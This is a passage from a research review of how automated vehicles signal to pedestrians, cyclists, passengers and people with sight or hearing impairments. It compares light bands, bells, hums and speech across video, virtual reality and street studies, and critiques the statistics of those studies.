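Seven comments called the voice intuitive and clear, seven called it scary and unpleasant, and five said it was too soft to be urgent. A different recording might have solved the last problem, so the result is weak evidence against speech in general. A human voice was one of the two most popular sounds in Bai and colleagues' survey, but mostly for a crossing where the car was in plain view. A voice that suddenly comes from a parked car at night is more likely to startle people.

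This scenario posed a difficulty of its own because the danger was a second car that the pedestrian might not have seen, and nobody can tell from "stop" or a beep where to look. In four comments, participants said that the reason for the warning was unknown, and in three, that it was hard to tell where the sound came from and why. However, participants also said in four comments that the word "stop" makes people stop for the moment, which may be all that a warning needs to achieve.

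### Complementary and duplicated content

Ahn and Lim conclude that a visual and an auditory signal work best when they complement each other. They recommend putting the message in one channel and supporting information in the other, such as the word "stop" on a display with a beep. Serrano and Nigay (2009) make a similar distinction for computers that people operate through several channels. *Temporal Aspects of CARE-based Multimodal Fusion* lists complementarity and redundancy among the basic relationships between channels. By this distinction, a car's signals are complementary when the light and the sound each supply something the other lacks, and redundant when both give the same message, as with "stop" on a display and "stop" from a loudspeaker.

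The counts for the four combinations give this idea some support.

| | With the beep | With the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Light band | 45 | 42 |
| Text | 56 | 45 |

Replacing the light band with text raised the count by 11 when the warning was a beep, but by only 3 when it was a voice that already said "stop". This difference would be expected if a second "stop" adds little, but with 63 comparisons for each warning, it could easily have arisen by chance.

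The idea that the channels complement each other also fails to predict the order of the combinations. Ahn and Lim recommend a spoken "stop" with a red light as another complementary pair, yet the light band with the voice ranked last of the four. The light band with the beep, which contained no explicit message, did as well as the text with the voice. Participants liked the text and disliked the voice, which explains much of the order without any theory of how channels fit together. Ahn and Lim also found that the effect of a sound on clarity depended on the visual signal it accompanied (p = 0.019), which they take as further evidence that the channels complement each other. A significant interaction doesn't show that by itself, because it would also appear if a second signal added less than the first.

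A later experiment from the same university supports the narrower claim that warnings work better with an explicit message. Lim and Kwon (2023), in *How to Design the eHMI of AVs for Urgent Warning*, used a similar accident but showed it from the driver's seat, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind another vehicle. Viewers continuously rated how willing they were to stop. In one of two sets of results, their willingness passed 4 on the scale after 19.6 seconds when there was no signal, 18.5 seconds with a vertical visual signal, and 17.0 seconds when that signal also included text. Adding text brought the response forward by about 1.5 seconds. All the signals were visual, so the experiment doesn't show whether a beep would have helped further.

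In Haimerl and colleagues' study, the light and the sound were both meant to show that the car was yielding, but they contradicted each other for participants who heard the sound as a warning. Ahn and Lim's beep also reminded people of a vehicle warning, but this helped because it accompanied the word "stop". The similar sounds led to different results at least partly because only Ahn and Lim's matched its message. The studies can't show whether combined signals are better suited to warnings than to yielding messages, because they differed in both the kind of message and the match between the signals. To separate these effects, researchers would have to pair the same green light, in separate trials, with a sound that people associate with permission to cross and one they associate with danger.

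Repeating a message in sound and light has advantages that neither study was designed to detect. People respond faster to a sound and a light together than to either alone. *A comparative analysis of response times shows that multisensory benefits and interactions* gives the example of a phone that rings and flashes at the same time. Researchers have studied this effect for over a hundred years. People in these experiments only have to react to a signal, whereas a pedestrian also has to decide what it means, but a quick reaction is still useful when the message is "stop".

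Giving the same message in text and speech also means that someone who misses one can still get the message from the other. A blind pedestrian would hear the whole message from the voice. Participants favoured the text with the beep, but a blind pedestrian would get only the beep, and the sighted students' most common complaint about the beep was that they didn't know what it meant.

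## A laboratory video experiment with light, bell and hum

Dey and colleagues tested whether adding a sound to a light makes pedestrians willing to cross sooner. In their 2024 experiment, 29 people moved a slider continuously while a car approached on video. The earlier methods can't answer this question, because Haimerl and colleagues asked for one yes or no after each clip, and Ahn and Lim had people choose between warnings they had already seen. Dey and colleagues tested a light, two sounds and every combination of the three on the same filmed car, which makes theirs the most controlled video test of the question. Every signal made people more willing to cross in front of a yielding car than no signal did. Adding sound to the light made no significant difference, although many participants had strong feelings about the combinations.

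### Three signals, eight combinations

The light was the cyan band on the bumper, which pulsed only when the car was going to yield. The bell rang only when the car was yielding, at the same rate as the pulsing light (0.75 times a second), until the car was ready to set off again.

The hum, which the researchers call a drone, played continuously. Its pitch fell only when the car was yielding, not when it merely slowed down, and stayed low while the car stood still. The frequency changed by 3% for each km/h. If that means 3% of the resting frequency, the frequency at 50 km/h was two and a half times the resting frequency, so the pitch fell by more than an octave as the car yielded from that speed to a stop.

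The light, bell and hum could each be on or off, which gives eight versions of the car: one with no signal, three with one signal, three with two and one with all three. Only three versions combined light and sound, because one of the pairs was the bell and the hum. The clips also included engine noise, so even the car with no signal wasn't silent.

### 48 clips and a slider

The participants were university students and staff, 21 women and 8 men, with an average age of 30. All had normal or corrected vision. They stood side-on to a 55-inch screen, about 1.5 metres away, and imagined standing at a kerb with the road stretching away to their left. The road in the film was straight and empty, with no crossing that gave pedestrians priority.

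The car approached at 50 km/h and then either stopped for the pedestrian, drove past at the same speed, or slowed to 20 km/h and drove past. Participants saw each behaviour twice with each of the eight versions of the car, for a total of 48 clips. The researchers grouped the clips by signal and shuffled the order of the groups. The car stopped in only 16 clips, so participants couldn't assume that it would stop.

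The slider ran from 0 to 100, and a computer recorded its position ten times a second. Participants used it to report their willingness moment by moment, instead of looking back on the clip. Dey and colleagues call this an objective measure, although it is still self-reported.

After each group of clips, participants filled in the full 26-pair UEQ, which adds up to 208 ratings in a session of about an hour. At the end they ranked the light, the bell and the hum, then discussed their impressions for about ten minutes.

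### When the car gave way

The light began to pulse 15 metres before the car began to brake, or about 1.1 seconds earlier at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car slowed at 2.4 m/s², so it needed another 5.8 seconds (13.9 ÷ 2.4) to stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian. By this calculation, the light began to pulse about 6.9 seconds before the car stopped. Dey and colleagues report about 9 seconds, which doesn't fit their own distances unless the driver braked much less evenly than they describe.

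People became less willing to cross as the car got closer, and their willingness dropped furthest when the car gave no signal. With any of the seven signals, willingness rose again after the signal began. The overall effect of the signal was large (F = 25.70, partial eta squared 0.479). F would typically be near 1 if the eight versions of the car made no difference. The partial eta squared means the version accounted for about 48% of the variation in willingness left after setting aside stable differences between people and changes over time.

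These figures cover all eight versions, including the car without a signal. When the researchers compared the versions in pairs, each of the seven signals differed from no signal (p < 0.001), but no two signals differed significantly from each other.

Dey and colleagues also repeated the comparison every half second. The distances and speeds in the table assume even braking.

| Time before the stop | Distance to the pedestrian | Speed | Signals significantly different from no signal |
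|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s (light starts to pulse) | 60 m | 50 km/h | None |
| 5.8 s (braking starts) | 45 m | 50 km/h | None |
| 5.5 s | 41 m | 48 km/h | Light; bell; light and bell; all three |
| 5.0 s | 35 m | 43 km/h | The same four, plus light and hum; bell and hum |
| 4.5 s to 0.5 s | 29 m to 5 m | 39 to 4 km/h | All seven |
| 0 s | 5 m | 0 km/h | None |

The signals helped during most of the braking. Their effect peaked about 3 seconds before the stop, when the car was about 16 metres away and travelling at 26 km/h. Once the car had stopped, no single signal differed significantly from the no-signal condition, presumably because people could see that the car was stationary.

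The hum on its own took a second longer than the light or the bell to differ from no signal, possibly because its pitch followed the car's speed. The pitch could not begin to fall until the car braked, about 1.1 seconds after the light had started to pulse. The hum was never significantly worse than another signal, so the delay is only weak evidence that a sound tied to speed can't give as much advance notice as a light or a bell, which a car can switch on before it brakes.

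### When the car slowed but drove on

When the car slowed to 20 km/h and kept going without a signal, people became more willing to cross as it slowed, then abruptly less willing when they realised it wasn't going to stop. With signals, willingness stayed lower throughout the last five seconds. This effect (partial eta squared 0.130) was much smaller than for the yielding car, and only the combination of all three signals differed significantly from no signal. When the car drove past at a constant speed, the signals had no significant effect (p = 0.230), which makes sense because the car's movement was already clear.

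The triple combination passed a threshold that the other signals missed, but it did not differ significantly from any of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that three signals protect people better than one.

None of the signals warned participants about the slowing car. The light kept glowing, the hum kept its pitch and the bell stayed silent. In the clips with only a bell, the car looked and sounded the same as it did without a signal, so participants could learn something from the silence only because they knew a yielding car would have rung. One participant described this as a clear instruction not to cross if there was no bell. This rule works in a laboratory where every car has a bell. On a street where only some cars have bells, pedestrians could learn very little from not hearing one, and they could also miss a real bell in the noise.

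### Ratings and rankings

Ratings differed significantly between the eight versions of the car on all six UEQ scales. Most signals scored higher than no signal on most scales, but the hum alone was not significantly more attractive or easier to understand. The seven signals didn't differ significantly from one another on any scale. The overall effect was strongest for novelty and weakest for ease of understanding, so some of the signals' advantage over no signal came from their novelty, which the questionnaire scores as a positive quality.

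In the final ranking, the bell came first on average, the light second and the hum last, but the order was not significant (p = 0.073). Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that can be calculated from the same test, is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Participants may still have had strong preferences, because strong preferences that differed from person to person would produce the same result.

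### What participants said

The interviews support that reading. The table shows how many of the 29 participants volunteered a positive or negative view of each signal.

| Signal | Liked it | Disliked it or found it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 7 |
| Bell | 12 | 5 |
| Hum | 9 | 13 |
| All three together | 3 | 14 |

Complaints about the light were mostly practical. Participants found it hard to tell from a distance whether the band was pulsing or steady, and some said watching for the change was tiring. The bell was easier to judge because it was either ringing or silent. Many found it friendly, but it reminded others of a level crossing or made them feel they had to hurry.

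Those who liked the hum could hear from it how fast the car was slowing. Others called it ominous or irritating, and eight were unsure whether the falling pitch was a message or just the Doppler effect. The Doppler effect lowers the pitch by only about 4% as an approaching car slows from 50 km/h to a stop, whereas the hum was designed to fall by more than half. But participants didn't know that, and a signal that pedestrians can mistake for the Doppler effect is a poor way to tell them a car is going to stop.

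Eleven participants said that combined signals could complement each other and reassure them. Several mentioned getting confirmation, and one pointed out that a person who missed the bell could still see the light. Fifteen said they had focused on one signal, some on the light and others on the sound, and tuned out the rest. Fourteen found all three signals together unpleasant, using words such as "chaotic" and "overwhelming".

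Dey and colleagues conclude that most people preferred one light with one sound and that most disliked the triple combination. The first claim rests entirely on the interviews, because participants ranked only the single signals, and the researchers give no count for it. Eleven people found combinations reassuring, which is not a majority and not quite the same as preferring them. The count for the second claim is 14 of 29, just under half. Participants could talk about whatever had stood out, so more of them may have held these views without mentioning them. Ranking all eight versions would have settled the matter, but the researchers wanted to keep the task simple.

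The dislike of the triple combination also doesn't show up clearly in the questionnaire, even though "unpleasant–pleasant" is one of its word pairs. Perhaps high ratings from people who enjoyed the combination offset low ratings from those who didn't. People may also have judged it more harshly when looking back over the whole session than just after seeing it.

### How much a lack of difference can show

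The eight versions of the car form 28 possible pairs, and with that many comparisons, one could look significant by chance. To reduce that risk, Dey and colleagues used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 28 and so requires a p-value below 0.0018. By a rough calculation, 29 people would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.8 standard deviations of the within-person differences. If that standard deviation was 15 points on the slider, the experiment would probably have missed an average advantage of less than about 12 points.

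The correction also makes the printed p-values look more conclusive than they are. They have evidently been multiplied by 28 and capped at 1, so any original value above 0.036 would appear as 1.000. The p = 1.000 printed for light against light with bell therefore does not show that the two were identical.

The hypotheses would still have failed under a milder correction. The researchers had predicted that the light would work better with the bell, with the hum and with both, and correcting for only those three comparisons would have set the threshold at 0.017. All three have a printed value of 1.000 after correction, so their original values were above 0.036 and would have missed that threshold too.

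The comparisons between signals hint at a difference involving the hum. Of the 21 comparisons, five have a printed p-value below 1.000, from 0.117 to 0.559. Before the correction, all five would have been below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. All five compare a signal without the hum to one with it, and four involve the light with the bell. Together with the hum's slow start, this suggests that the hum was the weaker sound and may have made the combinations that contained it less effective. A larger experiment might find that a bell is worth adding and a hum isn't, but this one can't establish that, and the five comparisons overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence.

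The researchers treated the eight versions as unrelated conditions, but a different analysis of the same data could have been more sensitive. Each signal was on in four versions and off in the other four, so they could have compared all the clips with a bell to all those without one, then checked whether the bell helped less when the light was also on. This would have used every participant's data for each question and needed far fewer than 28 tests.

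Dey and colleagues also infer that combined signals do no harm, since they did not perform worse than single ones. This inference has the same weakness as the claim that combined signals bring no benefit, because the sample could miss a moderate difference in either direction.

Participants had only one car to watch, and they already knew what each signal meant and that it was reliable. A bell with the same meaning as the light therefore added no information and could help only if participants noticed it before the light. The instructions probably inflated the advantage of signals over no signal, because a cooperative participant would move the slider up when the light pulsed.

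Signals sometimes fail outside the laboratory. In an experiment at TU Dresden, *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent* (2024), trust fell sharply after a car failed to yield and took longer to recover than crossing behaviour did, roughly the reverse of what Kaleefathullah and colleagues found. A pedestrian who has been misled by a light might well want a second signal to confirm it, but nobody in the experiment with the light, bell and hum was misled by one.

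Adding the bell to the light made no significant difference, and this result is more persuasive because the conditions suited the bell. Seven participants had trouble seeing whether the light was pulsing, so a clear sound could have helped. There was also no traffic noise and no other car that could have been ringing.

### Why the extra signals may not have helped

Dey and colleagues think timing may matter more than whether a signal is visual or auditory, so people would respond in much the same way to signals that gave the same information at the same moment. They take the idea from *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction*, in which Pelikan and Jung explored sounds for autonomous shuttle buses. That paper examines what a sound can accomplish at different moments, so it doesn't directly compare sound with light. The explanation fits the light and the bell well, since responses to both differed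 from responses to no signal at the same half-second. It fits the hum less well, because its pitch started to fall later.

The researchers explain the complaints about overload with Mayer's redundancy principle. The principle plausibly explains why people felt overwhelmed, but it would also imply slower or more hesitant decisions, which the researchers did not find. The fifteen participants who ignored the extra signals offer a simpler explanation for both results. Someone who relies on one signal will not decide sooner when others are added, but may still find it tiresome to ignore them.

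This would also mean that averages hide a possible benefit of using both a light and a bell, which is that one pedestrian can rely on the light and another on the bell. That choice made little difference in the laboratory, because people who preferred one signal could manage well with the other. It would matter more to somebody who couldn't see the light or hear the bell.

Earlier studies had tended to favour combined signals, and the researchers suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Those studies took place in China, South Korea and North America, while theirs was European, and they used other visual signals, such as arrows and icons. The researchers can't test either explanation with their data. The second is a little surprising, because an arrow or icon should be easier to understand than an abstract band of light, so a sound should add less to it. The researchers also acknowledge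 that people always judge particular lights and sounds, so no single set can represent all combined signals. Their results therefore support the conclusion that these two sounds added little to this light, which is narrower than the abstract's statement that the type of signal "had relatively little impact".

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest follow-up is by Xu and colleagues, whose team includes Dey and Colley from the original study. In virtual reality, 36 people, 11 of them deaf or hard of hearing, crossed in front of cars that always signalled with a light band and text. In some conditions the car also rang a similar bell or announced "I'm stopping". Average trust was 3.39 out of 5 without an added sound, 3.67 with the bell and 3.86 with speech. The sounds had no significant effect on when people stepped into the road.

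Xu and colleagues also played recorded street noise, which the video experiment had lacked. When the noise was loud, averaging about 70 decibels, people trusted the bell less than in a quiet street, and 4 of the 25 hearing participants could not hear it. The video experiment's results for the sounds were therefore probably better than they would have been with loud street noise.

*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* describes a related experiment with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. With visual signals, participants stepped out 6.0 to 6.4 seconds after the car began to slow, compared with 7.1 seconds without them. Speech had no significant effect on this timing. It raised ratings of usefulness (on a scale from −2 to +2), but mainly for the car without a visual signal, from an average of 0.07 to 0.84. For a car with a light band, the average rose only from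 0.96 to 1.16. This is close to what we would expect from the video experiment.

Dey and colleagues found no significant gain on any UEQ scale from adding a sound to the light. Both papers present their better ratings for sound as agreeing with that study, but their results agree with it on crossing decisions, not on ratings.

The two virtual reality experiments also suggest how much ratings depend on the other signals participants see. A light band with text, without added speech or a bell, scored 1.44 for usefulness in one experiment and −0.02 in the other. Loud noise can explain only part of that gap, since it lowered usefulness by about 0.4 on average. In the first experiment, participants also encountered a car with no visual signal, which made the light and text seem better by comparison. In the second, every car had the light and text, so the version without an added sound was the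 plainest. Dey and colleagues included a car with no signal, and compared with that car, the seven working signals may have seemed more alike than they would have on their own.

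## Checks from virtual reality, staged encounters and the street

People in the surveys and video studies tended to prefer combined signals, but in the most controlled video experiment, adding a sound to a light did not make participants willing to cross sooner. Other researchers have compared signals by testing people walking in virtual reality, meeting a staged vehicle or sharing a street with driverless buses. The preference for combined signals largely holds in these settings. Sound seems to add most when the visual signal is weak or when people aren't already watching the vehicle. However, people on the street interpreted a repeated bell very differently from people in the laboratory.

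### Walking across a virtual street

For *Investigating pedestrian suggestions for external features on fully autonomous vehicles*, Deb, Strawderman and Carruth (2018) had 30 people in headsets walk across a virtual street in front of a driverless car. Deb's doctoral dissertation, *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), describes the set-up of what is evidently the same experiment. Participants physically walked the 5.5 metres of the crossing on the laboratory floor. They first practised in a virtual room, looking at a few objects and then walking out of the door, so that the novelty of the headset would affect their crossings less.

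The car showed a row of walking figures, the flashing word "Braking", a flashing smile or nothing. It could also beep, play music, announce "safe to cross" or stay silent. The signals continued until the car moved off. Participants rated the signals and their combinations on a seven-point scale.

Among the visual signals, people preferred the walking figures and the word "Braking", and among the sounds they preferred the spoken message. They least liked the car with no signal and the car that displayed a smile without sound. These results agree well with Bai and colleagues' questionnaire, in which a pedestrian silhouette and a human voice also did well. But the voice was the only one of the three sounds that stated a message, so people may have preferred it to the beep and the music because they want to be told something. A bell whose meaning they had already learned might have done better.

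Questionnaires at the start and end of the session showed that participants also became more accepting of driverless cars. Deb and colleagues attribute this to the signals, but some of the change could have come from repeatedly crossing safely in front of a virtual car. Women and people over 30 reacted most positively, but each group had only 13 people, so this finding is tentative.

He, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Pedestrian-AV Interaction Is Affected by the eHMI*, used virtual reality to show 12 people a driverless car turning right. They compared six signals built from text, symbols and a human-like voice. Participants preferred combined signals to single ones and liked a symbol with a voice best. Under Mayer's redundancy principle, a symbol with a voice should also be better than text with a voice, because people hear the words without having to read them as well. With 12 people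 and six options, though, a few different choices could have changed the order. Sound may also suit a turning car unusually well, because the car can approach a pedestrian from the side or from behind.

### What a voice adds to an arrow or a smile

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the most informative virtual reality numbers in *Evaluation of Multimodal External Human–Machine Interface for Driverless Vehicles in Virtual Reality*. They tested 12 versions of a driverless car on a two-way road. The car either yielded or drove on, and it showed an arrow, a smile or nothing. It could also speak in a human voice when it yielded or make a warning sound when it drove on.

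Each version received a percentage score. The score seems to reflect how safe people felt it was to cross, since it was higher when the car yielded and lower when it gave a warning. The table shows the averages.

| Visual signal | Yielding, silent | Yielding, with voice | Driving on, silent | Driving on, with warning sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.64% | 90.36% | 75.51% | 67.84% |
| Smile | 84.33% | 94.20% | 70.07% | 69.83% |
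| Arrow | 92.81% | 95.66% | 71.63% | 63.05% |

The voice raised the yielding car's score by about 11 points when there was no visual signal and by about 10 when the car smiled, but by only 3 when it showed an arrow. A voice therefore helped a poor visual signal much more than a good one. Deb and colleagues found a similar pattern, as their participants disliked the smile mainly when it came without a sound.

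Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because the silent arrow already scored 92.81% and had little room to improve. People's scores for the arrow were close together, so the 3-point gain is about half a standard deviation, and the voice may have had a real but modest effect. Dou and colleagues' tables do not include a test of that difference, but they do include one for the arrow against the smile, in which the arrow scored higher (p = 0.016). The voice alone scored slightly lower than the arrow alone but higher than the smile alone, so it would be too simple to conclude that one channel matters more than the other.

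When the car drove on, a lower score was better because people should not feel safe stepping out. Adding the sound to the arrow lowered the score by almost 9 points. Adding it to the smile had almost no effect, perhaps because a smile and a warning contradict each other. This somewhat supports the idea that sound is more useful in a warning than in a yielding message, although the two sounds were different and the scores varied a good deal from person to person.

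These figures are averages because several of the medians printed beside them seem to be in the wrong rows. For instance, the median listed for the yielding car with a smile is the same as the median for the arrow in a later table.

Researchers often cite the experiment for a different result, its comparison of single-modal and multimodal versions. Dou and colleagues report medians of 77.85% for the single-modal versions and 91.60% for the multimodal ones, a highly significant difference. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* summarizes this as showing that combined signals are more satisfactory and safer than single ones. But Dou and colleagues count the car's movement as a channel, so by their definition a braking car with an arrow is multimodal. The median for the single-modal versions is also lower than the average for any yielding car with a signal. This suggests that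 the single-modal versions had no added signal, in which case the comparison shows only that some signal is better than none.

### Staged encounters and cyclists

Ahn, Lim and Kim (2021), in *Comparative Study on Differences in User Reaction by Visual and Auditory Signals*, moved from virtual reality to a Wizard of Oz study with 18 people. They staged situations with an automated vehicle close to a pedestrian and measured how people responded, how quickly, and how strongly they felt warned. People understood the information best when the vehicle combined visual and auditory signals. In most cases sound was better at drawing a response, and people also rated it more highly as a warning.

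Of the results obtained without a screen or headset, this one is the most favourable to combined signals, and it fits the argument that sound is good at getting attention. Still, the sample was small, and two of the three researchers also worked on the later film study in which people preferred combined warnings, so the two results are not fully independent. Ahn and Lim explain that they chose a scenario with the vehicle close by for the film study because auditory signals are effective only at short range. If the vehicle was also close in the staged encounters, they provide little evidence about a car that begins to yield 40 metres away.

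Recent experiments gave different results depending on what people were doing. The two 2026 virtual reality studies of pedestrians, Xu and colleagues' study and *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, agree with the earlier surveys on ratings and with Dey and colleagues' video experiment on crossing.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Need for Additional Noise in Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, Sun (2024) found a clearer benefit for cyclists. Forty people, 32 of them men, cycled through virtual traffic in which driverless electric cars had a visual signal, with or without an alert sound. With the sound, cyclists noticed the cars earlier and braked more smoothly. Afterwards, they agreed that the sound made them feel safer.

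Sun concluded that a car with a visual signal still needs an artificial sound. This result is about noticing a vehicle rather than understanding that it will yield. A cyclist has to watch the road ahead and may not be looking at the car when its light comes on, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with pedestrians who were already watching the car.

### Sounds on driverless buses

Hannah Pelikan and Malte Jung tested sounds in real traffic, on self-driving shuttle buses in the Swedish city of Linköping. The buses followed a fixed route through a university campus and a nearby neighbourhood, with a safety driver on board. They could not steer around obstacles, so they braked whenever a cyclist or pedestrian came too close, often when a human driver would have carried on. A sign in Swedish reading "I can brake hard" had not solved the problem. The researchers wanted a sound that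 would make people keep their distance.

The researchers began by cutting video of the buses into clips of about 30 seconds, each showing the moments before a bus braked. They played the clips on a loop and made noises over them, first with their own voices and then with recorded sounds, to hear how quickly a sound became irrelevant as people moved. Then they taped a loudspeaker to the front of a bus and tried 12 sounds over four rounds of design. A researcher or the safety driver sat inside and played a sound from a phone when somebody was in the way. The tests produced eight hours of recordings.

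Hums worked poorly. The first idea was a hum that would get louder as people came closer, but low hums were hard to hear among the street's other low sounds. The safety driver strongly opposed a high-pitched, mosquito-inspired one, fearing it would scare passengers away. The buses already had an artificial motor sound, and people still came too close. However, Dongas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Moore, Currano and Sirkin in which an artificial engine sound made it clearer that a car intended to yield. A falling hum can reinforce braking that people are already watching, but it is a weak way to ask them to do something.

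**Jingles** announced the bus from further away. The researchers played 12 seconds of "The Wheels on the Bus", long enough for several groups of people to hear it as the bus passed. Cyclists moved aside early, and many people smiled. In one recording, two cyclists waved at the bus and one called it "cute". The tune may have reminded people of the ice cream vans that drive slowly around Swedish neighbourhoods. It also attracted people. A child got off a bicycle to dance, and a mother stopped the bus to ask where it was going, even though the sound was intended to prevent unnecessary stops.

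**Repeated bells, beeps and horns** got people to move. In one recording, three pedestrians stood in the road, one with his back to the bus. The safety driver rang a bell, and they began to look round and shift their feet. The driver rang again, then faster, and they took larger steps until the bus could pass. They seemed to treat each new ring as a sign that they had not moved far enough. Short repeated sounds also made cyclists swerve and a pedestrian wait at a crossing.

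People reacted in similar ways to different short sounds, whether a high bell, a horn, a hand bell or a rising saxophone phrase. But the same sound could make one person stop and another move, depending on where they were and what the bus was doing. Pelikan and Jung conclude that the timing of a sound may be as important as the choice of sound. Their conclusion does not cover how sound compares with light.

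The street tests raise a problem for Dey and colleagues' video experiment. Its participants knew that the repeated bell meant the car was stopping for them, but people in Linköping, who had received no explanation, took repeated ringing as a request to wait or get out of the way. A car that rings while giving way could therefore keep people on the kerb or make them feel hurried. However, the buses usually rang while moving towards people. A car that rings as it brakes might give a different impression, since by Pelikan and Jung's reasoning the bell's meaning would depend on what the car was doing.

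The researchers present selected scenes and explicitly do not claim that these reactions are the most frequent. They did not compare matched journeys with and without sound. The bus also carried large signs warning people about the cameras, which may have made passers-by pay more attention to it than usual. The tests can show what effects a sound can have in traffic, but not how often it will have them.

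The researchers also found that sounds that seemed too loud and intrusive in an office were sometimes barely noticeable on a busy road. People who rate a bell in a quiet room may therefore reject one that would be right for the street.

### Several vehicles at once

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments involve one pedestrian and one automated vehicle. Participants who rate a car's bell, for example, are not asked to imagine a street full of cars using it. The paper's virtual reality experiment had 40 participants and more realistic traffic. In the pedestrian scenes, equal numbers of automated and ordinary cars drove past in the near lane. Only ordinary cars used the far lane, and they did not stop. After 18 seconds, the next automated car stopped and its light band pulsed. Some scenes added bystanders, and others added a cyclist who crossed the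 participant's path.

Participants also took the roles of a driver and a cyclist. In all three roles, the light made them feel safer, increased their trust and reduced their mental effort. So a light band can still help when there is other traffic to watch. But the pedestrian encountered only one yielding car, and no car used sound, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several vehicles signal together.

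Judging from simple arithmetic, sound signals would probably work badly when several cars use them at once. If four cars at a junction each rang Dey and colleagues' bell at 0.75 rings a second, a pedestrian would hear three rings a second with no clear rhythm. Ten equally loud bells would be about 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

On a two-lane road, a pedestrian might also step out on hearing the bell of a car that has stopped in the near lane, without noticing that a car still approaching in the far lane has not sounded one.

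### The people inside

Passengers also have to listen to their vehicle's announcements, but surveys of pedestrians don't cover passengers' views. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Silent External Human–Machine Interface (eHMI) Enough?*, had 24 people aged 22 to 29 ride a self-driving wheelchair around an indoor route in Japan. The wheelchair is open and its top speed in the experiment was 1 metre per second, so passengers were close to the pedestrians and could hear everything.

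Each passenger rode three laps and met an actor at a blind corner four times per lap. The wheelchair signalled that the actor could go first, the actor said "No, after you", and the wheelchair responded with a thank-you message. On one lap it used only text and animated eyes on a display. On another it also spoke in a neutral voice ("After you", "Thank you"), and on a third its wording was more effusive ("You are so kind. Thank you so much!"). The order varied between passengers.

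| Passengers' average rating | Text alone | Text and neutral voice | Text and effusive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Exchange was easy to understand (1 to 5) | 2.12 | 4.72 | 4.69 |
| Too much communication (1 to 5) | 1.28 | 1.40 | 3.04 |
| Felt awkward (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.41 | 3.16 |
| Worried about attracting attention (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.96 |
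| Practical quality (−3 to +3) | 1.04 | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | −0.28 | 0.92 | 2.02 |

Passengers disliked the silent version most, and only two of the 24 chose it as their favourite. They couldn't tell what the display was showing and heard only the actor's half of the conversation, so some felt left out. The neutral voice solved this without seeming excessive. Passengers found the effusive voice more enjoyable but less practical, and it made them more worried about attracting attention. Women were more concerned about attention than men across the three versions.

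The two voices had almost the same overall score on the short User Experience Questionnaire (1.66 for the neutral one and 1.78 for the effusive one), but they had opposite strengths.

For this kind of vehicle, sound was a benefit to passengers as well as a possible nuisance, though a second display facing the passenger might have served the same purpose silently. The result may not apply to enclosed cars, whose passengers can't usually hear pedestrians and so wouldn't feel excluded from a conversation. They might still find their own vehicle's sounds too loud. On the Linköping buses, the built-in bell was much louder inside than outside, where people needed to hear it.

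Passengers in Liu and colleagues' study heard the voices at eight encounters in a session of about an hour. A taxi passenger crossing a city might hear "After you" at every junction, and a voice that is pleasant over eight encounters could become tiresome within a week.

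## Pedestrians who cannot rely on both sight and hearing

Most participants in the studies so far could both see and hear the car. The accessibility argument for combined signals concerns pedestrians who can't do both, including blind people, who can't see a light band, and deaf people, who can't hear a bell. Others may temporarily miss one type of signal, for example while looking at a phone or wearing headphones. A car that uses only light or only sound fails to reach some of these people, while one that uses both could reach nearly all of them.

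This argument holds even if combined signals are no clearer or more popular than single ones, because it depends on who receives the message, which an average rating can't show. But each part of the signal has to convey the whole message by itself, since a blind pedestrian receives only the sound and a deaf pedestrian only the light. Neither part must hinder people who don't need it. An added sound might sometimes do so, since people with intellectual disabilities seemed less willing to cross when a car added a pulsing sound to a green light.

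### Why blind pedestrians preferred speech

*Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop with six accessibility experts from a German association for people with impaired vision. Four were blind, one had some sight, and the sixth was a sighted architect who uses a wheelchair. Participants took turns listening through headphones as a virtual car arrived at a crossing and gave each of six signals. The results include five participants' answers.

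| Signal | Intended meaning | Average rating | Would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light sound | Safe to cross | 4.00 | 3 of 5 |
| Speech | "Stopping", "I see you" | 3.40 | 3 of 5 |
| Artificial electric-car sound | How the car is moving | 3.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Vibrating phone | Safe to cross | 2.00 | 1 of 5 |
| Horn | Walk | 1.80 | 0 of 5 |
| Bell | The car is about to start moving | 1.40 | 0 of 5 |

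The researchers concluded that participants received speech best, although the traffic-light sound has the highest average rating. The gap between the two means little with five ratings per signal, and the researchers' conclusion reflects a worry that participants raised about the traffic-light sound. They wouldn't know whether it came from a car or a real traffic light. One participant said that the sound from a traffic light would mean it was "dead certain that you can cross".

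Speech also avoided the ambiguity of the horn and the bell. A driver who honks may be greeting someone, warning them or letting them pass. Without visual context, participants always took the horn and the bell as warnings, and the sudden short sounds frightened them. The horn therefore failed, because it was supposed to invite people to walk. The bell in this test meant that the car was about to drive off, so refusing to cross was the right response.

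Sighted people can watch a car brake as they hear its bell, so the car's movement helps them work out what the bell means. This may be why respondents who had encountered driverless shuttles generally preferred beeps to spoken words, while the workshop participants preferred words.

The participants also wanted the message to last. "One word is not enough for me because you may not be prepared", one said. The car could repeat the message, but with pauses so that they could listen to the traffic.

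Participants supported the two-sense principle, an accessibility norm under which a signal should reach at least two senses. For a blind person, the second sense could be touch. Participants rejected using a phone for this, because it is often in a backpack and they have only one free hand, but they liked the idea of a vibrating cane.

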